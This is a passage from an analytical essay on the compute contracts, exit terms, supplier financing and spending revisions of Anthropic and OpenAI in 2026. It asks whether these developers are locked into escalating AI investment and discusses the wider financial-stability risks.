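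Amodei was fairly sure that extremely capable AI would arrive within a few years, but unsure how quickly customers would then start paying for it. Amodei thought that could take from one year to five at most. A successful new model would therefore not resolve that uncertainty, because the decisive evidence is sales, which come later.

Anthropic chose to order less compute than its growth rate suggested, accepting that it might have to turn customers away. In the example's terms, it reduced the amount it had to commit before the news. Amodei added that some unnamed rivals seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports his remarks alongside the investment plans of much larger companies, including $200bn for Amazon in 2026 and up to $185bn for Google's parent, Alphabet. Those companies have other large businesses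 to absorb a mistake, so they can sensibly take a bigger risk than Anthropic.

The bet soon looked cautious. Anthropic (2026) reported that its revenue was running at more than $47bn a year by early May. Its revenue per dollar spent on compute rose from $0.40 at the start of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, partly because demand had outgrown the capacity it ordered earlier. But the delay between ordering capacity and receiving it can also hurt margins. According to Tom's Hardware, the company has warned that they may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue it is meant to support.

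Amodei also explained that compute customers don't want is left for research. In a simplified model of the industry, a developer pays $100bn a year for compute and plans to use half for serving customers, which brings in $150bn, and half for research and training, for a profit of $50bn. If demand is a third lower than expected, revenue is $100bn and the profit disappears. If demand is 40% lower, the developer loses $10bn, but it needs only $30bn of its compute for customers and has $70bn left for research.

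Weak sales could therefore speed up research for a while. They would not slow AI down until the developer ran short of money or its contracts ended.

### Money that arrives at the next milestone

Investors can also pay in stages, releasing money each time the company reaches an agreed milestone. This protects them from paying for a stalled project and motivates the people running the company, since the next payment depends on what they do. In Jovanovic and Szentes' model, venture capitalists keep paying only while the founder keeps working. They cite Gompers (1995), which found that venture capitalists drop bad projects and give good ones more money. That result seems to conflict with Guler's, although investors could drop many bad projects and still keep others too long.

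Milestone payments can help a company stop or encourage it to continue, depending on what triggers them. If an investor in the two-stage data centre pays only when early sales reach a certain level, weak sales mean less money for the developer as well as poorer prospects, so it has two reasons to stop. If the investor instead pays when stage two begins, regardless of early sales, the payment rewards the developer for continuing. Nvidia's 2025 plan to invest in OpenAI as each gigawatt of capacity came into use was closer to the second arrangement, though the companies later revised it.

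A developer that sells shares gives up part of the company in return for the money. But the money may be worth more to it than the shares if nobody else will invest after bad news, or if a supplier pays a generous price because it expects some of the money back as orders. If this extra benefit is s, then after bad news going on yields s − 6 and stopping still costs k, so the developer does better by going on whenever s + k is more than 6. Neither an exit charge of 3 nor an extra benefit of 4 would be enough alone to keep it building, but the two together would, without its managers making any error about sunk costs.

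Suppliers besides Microsoft and Nvidia have backed Anthropic. Its May 2026 funding round raised $65bn, including $15bn that large cloud companies had promised earlier. Amazon, which sells compute to Anthropic, provided $5bn of that $15bn. The memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also invested. The announcement mentions no milestones, so it doesn't show that any of this money depended on further orders. Still, a supplier that gives up on a company and moves its money to a better one may lose a customer, a risk that a venture capitalist doesn't face.

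## What have AI developers promised to pay, and what could they cancel?

In the example of a two-stage data centre, an exit charge of $6bn made the right to stop worthless. The amount a real developer would pay to stop depends on contracts that companies usually keep private. Anthropic had to describe many of its contracts in an S-1, the registration statement a company must file before it can sell shares to the public. OpenAI has published nothing comparable, so outsiders know much less about its contracts.

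### Anthropic's $900.9bn

Anthropic first gave a total on 2 November 2026, in an amendment to its S-1 that listed $895.4bn promised under purchase contracts and leases. Infobae reports that $69.8bn of this falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and about $447.5bn by the end of 2030. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that a second amendment, on 10 November, raised the total to $900.9bn, with about half due by the end of 2030.

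The other half is spread over 2031 to 2045. If everything in the first amendment goes ahead, payments will average about $116bn a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, and about $30bn a year after that. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96bn, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about $68bn a year, so Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing or investors to keep adding money to pay for what it has ordered.

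In September, CNA had reported a much lower figure of $518bn, from a confidential draft of the prospectus. That figure covered six partners over about a decade: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker AMD. The draft's sums for those six add up to $518bn, so the figure left out everyone else, including the cloud companies Nscale and Lambda and the landlords of many data centres. Several contracts have also grown since the draft. Microsoft's minimum has risen from $31.4bn to $44.9bn, and the ceiling on SpaceXAI's contract from $84.5bn to $120.5bn.

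The commitments grew quickly during 2026. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6bn at the end of 2025 to about $265.6bn at the end of June. Over the same six months, its signed leases that had not yet started rose from about $50.2bn to $321.4bn. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts such leases at an estimated $451.2bn by the end of September.

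Very little of this is sunk cost. Anthropic rents most of the computing capacity it uses, and it spent only $482m on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. The large payments are still to come, and many would be exit costs if it stopped. So if Anthropic ends up paying for capacity it no longer wants, the reason may be its contracts.

### Which contracts could Anthropic leave?

The table shows the seven largest contracts with named suppliers. It follows a list in Tom's Hardware, with the newer Google figure from Infobae.

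| Supplier | Amount | Term | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2bn in rent, before interest | Five-year leases, the first starting in 2026 | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google commits a material breach and doesn't fix it |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
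| Amazon | At least $110bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a material breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to May 2033 | If Microsoft commits a material breach and doesn't fix it, or for capacity it fails to deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | Into 2033 | If Nscale misses delivery or availability targets, or commits a material breach and doesn't fix it |
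| Lambda | About $41.3bn | Into 2034 | Either side can end $34.9bn of it if Lambda doesn't secure the building in time; otherwise only for missed delivery or a material breach that Lambda doesn't fix |

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay, so it would still have to pay if it changed its plans for any reason. These contracts and the Broadcom leases total $437bn. Similarly, AIStockWire classifies $441.7bn of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable, about two-thirds of the $671.5bn it counts.

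Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI is far easier to cancel. Anthropic originally agreed to pay $1.25bn a month until May 2029, according to the prospectus of SpaceXAI's parent, SpaceX, quoted by Willison (2026). Later agreements have raised the payment to about $3.1bn a month once SpaceXAI delivers everything. The contract's headline value is up to $120.5bn, but after the initial periods Anthropic could leave by paying for the notice period, roughly another $9bn.

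The minimum payments Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft total about $2.9bn a month when spread evenly over the contracts' terms. Anthropic could cut its monthly bill by more than that by ending the SpaceXAI contract alone. Comparing total contract values is misleading here because the cloud contracts last years longer.

However, SpaceXAI could also take the capacity back on the same notice. It trains its own Grok models, and would most likely reclaim the capacity when compute is scarce and Anthropic needs it most. A developer that wants a guaranteed supply has to give up some of its freedom to leave, and Anthropic has mostly chosen guaranteed supply.

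A further part of the total, about $213.8bn of the $895.4bn, is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, facilities or regulatory approval, Infobae reports. That is nearly a quarter, but Anthropic cannot simply cancel all of it. A lease that depends on the landlord getting a loan and a permit, for example, becomes binding once the landlord has both, without Anthropic deciding anything.

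The Lambda contract may work this way. Hut 8, a bitcoin miner turned developer, is building the data centre as part of a $20bn campus in Texas. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic’s $35 billion Lambda Deal*, Nvidia leased the space a few weeks before Lambda and Anthropic signed. Lambda will fill it with Nvidia chips. Nvidia therefore seems to have some say over whether Lambda secures the building, and so whether Anthropic keeps its right to leave, while also profiting from the chips.

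Anthropic stages some of its decisions. Its stated strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). This resembles the order Quinn's advice would recommend, with the cheaper commitment first. But the cheaper commitment also lasts longer. The Broadcom chip leases run for five years, while some power and data-centre arrangements run for 20, with yearly price increases, minimum payments and fuel costs that Anthropic must cover without a cap. If Anthropic skipped the next generation of chips, it could still owe money for the building and its power until the 2040s.

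The $900.9bn does not include Anthropic's plans with Google and AMD, neither of which carries a fixed dollar commitment. Anthropic expects to receive $125bn to $150bn worth of Google's chips from 2028 to 2031, and its deal with AMD should exceed $20bn. For Google's chips, the payments depend on how much capacity the providers make available, and the exit terms are not public.

### OpenAI's contracts

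The newsletter AIStockWire counts $730.4bn of signed contracts for OpenAI, using suppliers' filings and company announcements. If a contract states only a maximum value, the total includes that maximum. The Amazon figure in the table below is the newsletter's Amazon total minus Anthropic's $110bn.

| Supplier | Amount | What suppliers have disclosed about exit |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300bn | Nothing |
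| Microsoft | $250bn | Nothing |
| Amazon | About $138bn | Nothing |
| CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4bn | OpenAI can cancel part |

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether OpenAI could leave the contracts that make up about 94% of the total, or what leaving would cost. OpenAI may have cancellation rights that haven't been disclosed, since suppliers have more reason to announce a large order than to advertise the customer's right to cancel it. But it may also have accepted long take-or-pay terms, which are common in Anthropic's contracts.

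Anthropic is the only buyer with a contract marked non-cancellable on the same newsletter's list. This reflects how much Anthropic has disclosed and doesn't show that OpenAI is freer to cancel. OpenAI has confidentially filed for a share sale of its own, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the sale won't happen in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, its announced totals are a poor guide to what it owes, especially since it has revised its overall spending plan.

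### How a separate company buys Anthropic's chips

Anthropic's largest obligation is to Broadcom, which helps Google design and make its AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Anthropic wanted more than a gigawatt of TPU capacity without paying about $35bn at once. In June 2026, Broadcom (2026) announced that it would meet the order through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that borrows money, buys the equipment and leases it to the user. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone supplied the first investors.

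Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how the arrangement works.

1. Anthropic agrees to lease the TPU systems for five years.
2. The vehicle borrows $34.5bn from investors, who rely on Anthropic's promise to pay rent.
3. The lenders release the money in about 16 instalments over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. The vehicle uses it to buy the systems and remains their owner.
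4. Anthropic uses the systems and pays rent to the vehicle, which pays interest and repays the loans.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment, and the proceeds go to the lenders.

The 16 instalments protect the lenders, because the vehicle never owes much more than the value of the equipment it has received. Although the money arrives in stages, Anthropic made its decision once, when it signed the lease, and nothing in Epoch AI's account suggests that it can refuse the later instalments.

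Broadcom guarantees $30bn of the debt, up to a maximum payment of $29bn, and $24bn of that debt carries 5.75% interest. The other $4.5bn has no guarantee and is repaid last, so it carries 8.5%. If the guarantee accounted for the whole gap of 2.75 percentage points, it would save about $660m a year in interest on the $24bn. The true saving must be smaller, because the $24bn is also repaid first.

On 26 October, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley announced a second, larger vehicle, with $63bn of financing for Broadcom equipment that Anthropic will lease. Deliveries start in 2027. About $43.5bn of the financing is senior debt, which the vehicle must repay first, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026).

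This time some lenders hesitated. ServerNews' *Broadcom договорилась с банками о кредитах на $63 млрд* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spent almost two months persuading the banks, some of which grew more uneasy as the deal approached. They stayed after winning higher interest rates and further assurances about the guarantee. Such caution offers some protection against escalation, since lenders can refuse to fund a stage that the developer wants to start. But the banks asked mainly for protection if Anthropic failed to pay, which does not require judging whether it needed the chips.

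Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2bn to build the data centres that house the first TPUs. They lease the buildings to the operator Fluidstack, which supplies Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At one site, Lake Mariner, Fluidstack's initial lease lasts ten years, twice as long as Anthropic's lease on the chips.

### Who would pay if Anthropic stopped?

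In the $63bn deal, Broadcom has promised to make up the difference if the equipment is worth less than 72.5% of the rent still owed. TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Broadcom, 63 miliardi per Anthropic* describes the Broadcom presentation that sets out this formula. If Anthropic stopped paying with $40bn still owed, Broadcom would cover any amount by which the equipment's value fell below $29bn, which is 72.5% of $40bn.

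| Value of the equipment | Broadcom pays | Lenders recover | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5bn | $24bn | $29bn | $11bn |
| $15bn | $14bn | $29bn | $11bn |
| $35bn | Nothing | $35bn | $5bn |

The senior lenders are repaid first, so the price of used TPUs matters little to them as long as Broadcom can pay. Blackstone and any other junior lenders would bear any shortfall first, unless they recovered the money from Anthropic. Broadcom bears most of the risk that the chips lose value, which gives it a strong reason to want Anthropic to keep paying.

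Broadcom expects its exposure to reach at most $43bn and then fall to zero over about five years as Anthropic pays its rent. It considers a payout unlikely. The maximums for this guarantee and the June one add up to $72bn, more than five times the $13.7bn of cash Broadcom generated, after investment, in the quarter to 2 August. The two guarantees will not peak on the same day, so this total overstates the risk. But Moody's, a ratings agency, has warned that the risk would grow if Broadcom did several such deals in a short time, and Broadcom did these two within five months.

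Reletting the equipment could be difficult. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* cites an analyst at another ratings agency, KBRA, who thinks TPUs are harder to relet than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers are set up to use them. Anthropic's largest and firmest obligation is for TPUs, while the chips it could most easily give up are the Nvidia ones that SpaceXAI supplies on 90 days' notice.

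Anthropic would also be most likely to miss rent payments when AI demand was weak and used chips were cheap. In that case, the example's $5bn row would be more realistic than its $35bn row.

Broadcom's guarantee protects the lenders but doesn't release Anthropic from its obligations. According to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, certain defaults could make a large part of Anthropic's lease payments due immediately, so missing one month's rent might mean owing years of it at once. Anthropic's credit rating is BB+, one step below investment grade, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Lenders evidently see some chance of a default even without a deliberate slowdown.

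### Loans that get dearer when revenue disappoints

Under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic can also borrow up to $42bn from Broadcom to cover quarterly payments on its five-year TPU lease. It would do this by issuing convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The $42bn limit is about a third of the $125.2bn that Anthropic will owe under the lease.

The notes normally pay 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, and the notes may convert into shares at 85% of the market price. On $10bn of notes, the extra interest would cost Anthropic $400m a year. Noteholders could also receive shares worth about $11.8bn for each $10bn of debt, at the expense of existing shareholders.

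These terms penalise slow growth whatever its cause. Anthropic would pay the same higher rate if customers preferred a rival's model or if it had deliberately held back one of its own. The penalty matters only if Anthropic sells the notes, which it is not obliged to do. It told investors that it expected to sell none before the public share sale, and the money from that sale may let it avoid them altogether. A company short of cash would find the notes harder to avoid, and a default could restrict its access to them when it most needed money.

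Other suppliers tie their money to delivery. Google and AMD link part of their funding to leases or to the start-up of their equipment, UA.News reports. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a credit facility that opens as Amazon reaches milestones in delivering compute, and closes 30 months after Anthropic's public listing. Such a facility could encourage Anthropic to carry on after bad news, since Amazon can deliver a data centre on time even if there is no demand for it. But Anthropic would have to repay what it borrows, so the facility rewards expansion less than a gift of the same size would.

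### Suppliers that own part of their customer

Anthropic has completed its share sale, pricing the shares at $83 on 18 November 2026. Trading began the next day at $111.50. Anthropic should receive about $79.4bn of the $81.3bn raised, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Another $26bn came from a private share sale to AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, and TSMC, which manufactures AI chips. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100bn at the $83 price.

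Some of this money may return to the companies that provided it. Suppose a chipmaker invests $5bn in a developer. The developer pays the money to a cloud company, which spends it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $5bn of sales, although no outside customer has yet paid for anything. Critics call such financing circular. It can still be sound if people later pay enough for the service that runs on the chips, but investors can learn very little from the first sales about whether they will.

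Owning shares gives a supplier mixed incentives. Google earns money from Anthropic's orders, so it would lose from a slowdown. But its stake in Anthropic is worth nearly as much as the minimum it expects Anthropic to spend over seven years, and it would lose much of that stake if it forced Anthropic into bankruptcy over an unpaid bill. A supplier with a large shareholding may therefore be more willing to renegotiate than one without. Broadcom, with $72bn of guarantees at risk, might also prefer a smaller rent to none. Nobody has tested this yet, and suppliers could equally use their shareholdings to press for growth.

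Outside shareholders can't do much to press Anthropic for faster growth through votes. Its seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Google and Amazon hold shares without votes, according to thezvi. Shareholders who want faster growth can complain or sell, and a falling share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money or pay staff in shares. This puts real pressure on Anthropic to expand but doesn't oblige it to.

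Raising money from the public may even make Anthropic less dependent on its suppliers. Cash from a supplier often comes with an order for that supplier's chips, whereas Anthropic can spend the proceeds of a public share sale as it likes. The company gave investors this reason for the sale, saying it would have more freedom to choose equipment and sources of funding. But it now has many more shareholders who paid a high price because they expected growth.

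### What partners can demand and what they can only expect

Anthropic's legal duties are mostly to pay money. None of the terms reported from the filing requires it to train a model, or even to switch the machines on. If it trained nothing for a year, Google could still demand its minimum payment, and the special-purpose vehicles could still demand their rent.

Partners' plans go well beyond these obligations. Broadcom described its June platform as a way to supply more than 20 gigawatts of compute to developers including Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028. The financing it announced that day covered a little over one gigawatt. At the same price per gigawatt, the full plan would cost nearly $700bn. Broadcom also expects its AI chip sales to double from about $115bn in its 2027 financial year to $230bn in 2028, and expects Anthropic to be its largest compute customer in 2027.

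If the developers ordered less than that, Broadcom would have no claim against them. It would still suffer if it had hired staff and reserved factory space to fill the expected orders, as would shareholders who had bought at prices that assumed the growth. Bennett faced a similar difficulty with Expo 86, because other people had made plans around his promises. AI developers have announced more than they have signed contracts for, and every partner that relies on an announcement has a reason to resist a change of plan.

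Expectations can also become binding. Anthropic and AMD expect their deal to exceed $20bn, but the amount becomes binding only as Anthropic takes capacity. In the convertible notes, a revenue forecast has already become a contract term, with a penalty for missing it. A developer that wants to stay flexible would have to check for such terms as closely as it checks the headline sum.

### Oracle, lenders and the share market

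Oracle depends on a single developer more than the other large suppliers do. All of its compute contracts on AIStockWire's list, worth about $300bn, are with OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon sell to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and have much larger businesses besides. Oracle has to provide the data centres and chips first, so if OpenAI paid less than it promised, Oracle would still owe its landlords and lenders what it had agreed to pay. Those lenders have a legal claim on Oracle but not on OpenAI, so their safety depends on Oracle's contract with OpenAI, and they may never have seen its exit terms.

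Many such obligations do not appear as debt in company accounts. According to Fortune (2026), Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Alphabet kept $662bn of data-centre commitments off their balance sheets. Meta, for example, gave a guarantee of up to $28bn but recorded no liability for it because it judged a payout unlikely. Moody's thought such accounting concealed the real risk. Investors who look only at reported debt may therefore underestimate how much depends on AI revenue.

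The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in its Financial Stability Report of 26 November 2026, as quoted by Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank thought this made trouble in one area more likely to spread to others. The large cloud companies were on course to issue more than $305bn of debt that year. This was over twice the 2025 figure and about 8% of all bonds from companies with investment-grade ratings, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*.

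The Bank put the same companies' exposure at more than $4tn when it also counted off-balance-sheet commitments. *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (Business Standard, 2026) reports the Bank's warning that these arrangements could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. The $4tn covers far more than the contracts of OpenAI and Anthropic, so it doesn't measure the damage that either could do by cutting back. But the two developers account for 89% of the $1.57tn in signed compute contracts that AIStockWire counts. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that financiers had made "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies.

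One developer's difficulties could raise costs for others. The Bank observed that stress at one firm can affect the terms on which lenders finance similar projects, and that some private lenders were already choosing more carefully among AI deals. If Anthropic asked to defer its rent, for instance, lenders might charge a higher rate to the next special-purpose vehicle, even one that served a healthy rival. Supplier guarantees protect individual lenders, but only by moving losses to a few large companies, and Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, has pointed out that this may concentrate risk in the financial system.

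In July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found little evidence that AI companies were making it harder for other borrowers to raise money. By November, the Bank thought their funding needs might be large enough to push up interest rates around the world. It also considered share prices stretched and very dependent on the profits investors expect from AI.

That confidence had just weakened. In one week of November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite share index lost more than $4tn in value, though prices later partly recovered. The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that the effect on other markets had so far been limited. A missed lease payment would test Broadcom's and Google's guarantees, but the fall in share prices did not.

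## Have AI developers raised or cut their compute plans after bad news?

A contract fixes what a developer owes for compute it has already ordered, but it can still choose whether to order more. Escalation in Staw's sense occurs when the people in charge know a course of action is failing and commit more to it because of what they have already committed. A company that spends more isn't escalating if the investment is succeeding, if its managers have not yet seen the bad figures, or if they have found a good new reason to continue.

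OpenAI offers the best chance to apply this test, because it missed revenue targets in early 2026 and then raised its compute plan. Anthropic also bought more compute in a quarter when its growth slowed.

### Four figures for one plan

OpenAI's headline numbers suggest a steep cut followed by a steep rise, but they cover different periods and different things.

| Date | Amount | Period | What it covers |
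|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About $1.4tn | Eight years, to about 2033 | Data-centre commitments |
| February 2026 | About $600bn | To 2030 | Compute |
| July 2026 | About $750bn | To 2030 | Compute |
| July 2026 | About $856bn | 2026 to 2030 | Compute and infrastructure |

In the autumn of 2025, the investor Brad Gerstner asked Altman on a podcast how OpenAI could commit to spending $1.4tn with a reported $13bn of revenue. Altman answered that revenue was well above $13bn (Ma, 2025). A few days later he wrote that the $1.4tn covered "the next 8 years" and that OpenAI expected yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions by 2030 (Bort, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR and about $1.4 trillion*).

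The $1.4tn total raised doubts about OpenAI's finances. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, reassured investors that the company planned to spend $600bn through 2030, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up*. Much of this apparent cut may come from the shorter period. Spread evenly over eight years, $1.4tn is $175bn a year, or $875bn for 2026 to 2030. If spending grew by 20% a year, only about $630bn would fall in those five years. OpenAI could have gone from $1.4tn to $600bn while hardly changing its plans for this decade. It has not published a yearly schedule for either figure, so outsiders can't tell how much it cut.

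In July, Mint reported that OpenAI had raised its projected spending on computing power to $750bn because of new agreements with cloud companies. An OpenAI presentation from the same month gave $856bn. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, calculates that this is about 43% more than February's $600bn, but warns that the presentation included infrastructure as well as computing power. The $750bn figure is more comparable to February's, so the rise was probably closer to 25%.

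News reports don't reliably distinguish OpenAI's commitments from its projections. Mint described the $750bn as projected spending, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) described a similar sum as commitments OpenAI had signed up for. The difference matters because OpenAI can lower a projection without breaking a contract.

### What OpenAI knew in July

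OpenAI's leaders knew about the missed targets well before July. In April the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had missed several monthly revenue targets and its goal for new users after losing ground to Anthropic in coding and business sales. According to The Standard's *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets*, Friar had told other leaders that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future compute if revenue grew too slowly. Quartz (2026) reports that board members had also questioned Altman's push to buy more. Altman and Friar called the Journal's report "ridiculous" and said they agreed on buying as much compute as they could.

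But a company can miss an ambitious target and still grow fast. Demand for OpenAI's services had also improved by the time the new plan became public. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that new models helped raise OpenAI's annualised revenue by about 20% in July, although the company had cut its prices sharply. Annualised revenue is roughly what a company would earn in a year if its latest sales continued.

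This explanation is incomplete because OpenAI must have negotiated the agreements behind the $750bn plan before news of it came out on 22 July. For example, it enlarged its Amazon contract at the end of February. Its executives may have known from internal tests that the next models were good, but they could not yet have known how much customers would pay for them.

OpenAI may also have had more money to spend on compute because it owed Microsoft less. It had agreed to give Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, which could have come to $135bn. Exame (2026) reports that a new agreement capped the total at $38bn, saving about $97bn, or nearly two-thirds of the increase from $600bn to $750bn. The saving can explain the increase only if the cap came after February's plan, and the sources disagree about the date. Exame dates the cap to October 2025, in which case February's plan should already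 have included it. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue*, describes it as part of a revised agreement in April 2026.

OpenAI also raised its forecast for 2030 revenue. In February it expected more than $280bn, according to Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*. The July presentation put the figure at $350bn, so the revenue forecast and the compute plan had both grown by about 25%. OpenAI may have raised both because it found stronger demand, or because it wanted more compute and needed a higher forecast to justify it.

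The Business Times' *OpenAI sees burning through US$278 billion by 2030* (2026) reports that OpenAI prepared the presentation for a computing deal, which is another reason for caution. A customer that wants years of capacity has to persuade its supplier that it will be able to pay, so it has a reason to show high expected revenue.

For a few months, sales supported the higher plan. Third-quarter revenue rose by about 50% to $10bn, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026). OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1bn to $10.9bn but fell from 150% to 109% of revenue, which meant the company was still spending more than two dollars for each dollar of revenue. Whatever the motives behind the July plan, these figures don't show that OpenAI was following a failing course of action.

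### The autumn slowdown

The September launch of GPT-6 produced a surge in sales, but growth then stopped. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50bn at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook. Hindustan Times attributes much of the shortfall to the weak reception of GPT-6.2, released that month.

OpenAI's spending had meanwhile run far ahead of plan. In February it had expected to burn about $25bn of cash in 2026. By December it expected to burn $45bn, and another $40bn in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). It also expected full-year 2026 revenue of $35bn, about 16% more than it had forecast earlier in the year, so weak sales over the year don't explain the increase. If cash burn is roughly spending minus revenue, its 2026 spending rose from a planned $55bn to about $80bn.

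The plateau looks less serious beside OpenAI's forecast to investors for the rest of 2026. 凤凰网's *曝OpenAI开支超预期80%！投资人已“感到厌倦* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected nearly $13bn of revenue in the fourth quarter. Annualised revenue of $50bn is $12.5bn a quarter, so OpenAI could miss its internal target badly and still come close to that forecast. The 2027 forecast of $105bn is much harder to meet, because a year with no further growth would bring in less than half of that.

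OpenAI replied that its enterprise revenue had doubled in the third quarter and its advertising business was growing rapidly (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). The enterprise figure predates the plateau, so it does little to explain what happened afterwards. Advertising had reached $3bn a year, which is a quick start for a new business but only about 6% of total revenue.

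This is the kind of ambiguous feedback that Bowen described. Two flat months might mean that one model was poor, that rivals had caught up, or that customers had less use for AI than OpenAI assumed. A better model could replace a poor one within weeks, but lower demand than expected would undermine the whole plan.

OpenAI could afford to wait for a clearer answer, because it had more than $130bn on its balance sheet at the end of September, enough for about three years at the cash burn it expects for 2027. But investors had become harder to persuade. The company cut the target for its latest funding round from $30bn to $20bn and accepted a valuation of about $1.25tn instead of $1.4tn or more. By early December it had raised $11bn of the $20bn and had given investors more time to decide.

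### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic's results for the same quarter can also look like escalation, because the company bought an extra $5bn of compute at short notice despite slower growth and an operating loss. Revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47%, and an operating profit of $974m became a loss of $567m. Revenue rose from $11.56bn to $16.96bn, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That increase of $5.4bn was smaller than the previous quarter's increase of about $6.8bn, so the slowdown isn't only the effect of a larger base.

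The company's explanation is that customers wanted more than it could supply. If so, the shortage may have held back growth, and buying capacity was the obvious response. Other figures support this account. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the past year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers spend now with what they spent before, was about 900%.

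The loss is also weak evidence of failure. Hindustan Times reports that it included a $2bn non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4bn. The other main cause was the expensive short-term compute. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) puts the adjusted operating margin at about 15%, down from 19%.

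Each dollar Anthropic spent on compute was bringing in slightly less revenue than before, though. Its compute bill rose to about $10bn, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) calculates that each dollar brought in $1.70. Financial Express's figures imply a little over $1.80 for the first half of the year, when revenue was about $16.3bn and the compute bill was nearly $9bn. Some of the compute went to research, which earns nothing immediately, so the compute used to serve customers probably brought in more per dollar.

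It is less clear how long the demand will last. Some developers pay for a model's answers to train their own models on them (distillation). Anthropic has been trying to limit this practice, and the filing doesn't show how much revenue depends on it. A company that orders years of capacity to meet demand it is trying to limit could end up with more capacity than it needs. Investors have also cut their year-end revenue forecast to about $74bn, presumably as an annual rate.

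The $5bn purchase does not meet the first condition for escalation, a failing course of action, because sales were growing. It also left Anthropic freer than a long contract would have, because the commitments were short. The long contracts Anthropic signed during 2026 matter more. Its purchase commitments reached about $314bn, up from $55bn at the end of 2025, according to Hindustan Times. If growth keeps slowing, those contracts will look like a mistake. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) describes the line between too many compute contracts and too few as thin, and Anthropic's expensive short-term purchase suggests that it had recently had too few.

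### Who has pulled back?

Companies have scaled down or rewritten several large AI deals since 2025, but none of these changes was a halt for safety reasons. The table lists the main cases and what made each change possible.

| Original plan | What happened | Why it was possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia would invest up to $100bn in OpenAI | Nvidia reduced the plan to $20bn to $30bn | The plan was not binding |
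| Nvidia would guarantee about $250bn for an OpenAI site in Ohio | Nvidia guaranteed up to $105bn | Nvidia had not yet signed |
| OpenAI would use Microsoft's cloud exclusively and share 20% of its revenue | The companies ended the exclusivity and capped the payments | Each side wanted something from the other |
| OpenAI would build its own data centres | OpenAI rented capacity from others | It had not yet borrowed the money |
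| Microsoft would rent Nvidia hardware from Oracle under a 2023 deal | Microsoft is leaving the deal | The exit terms are not public |

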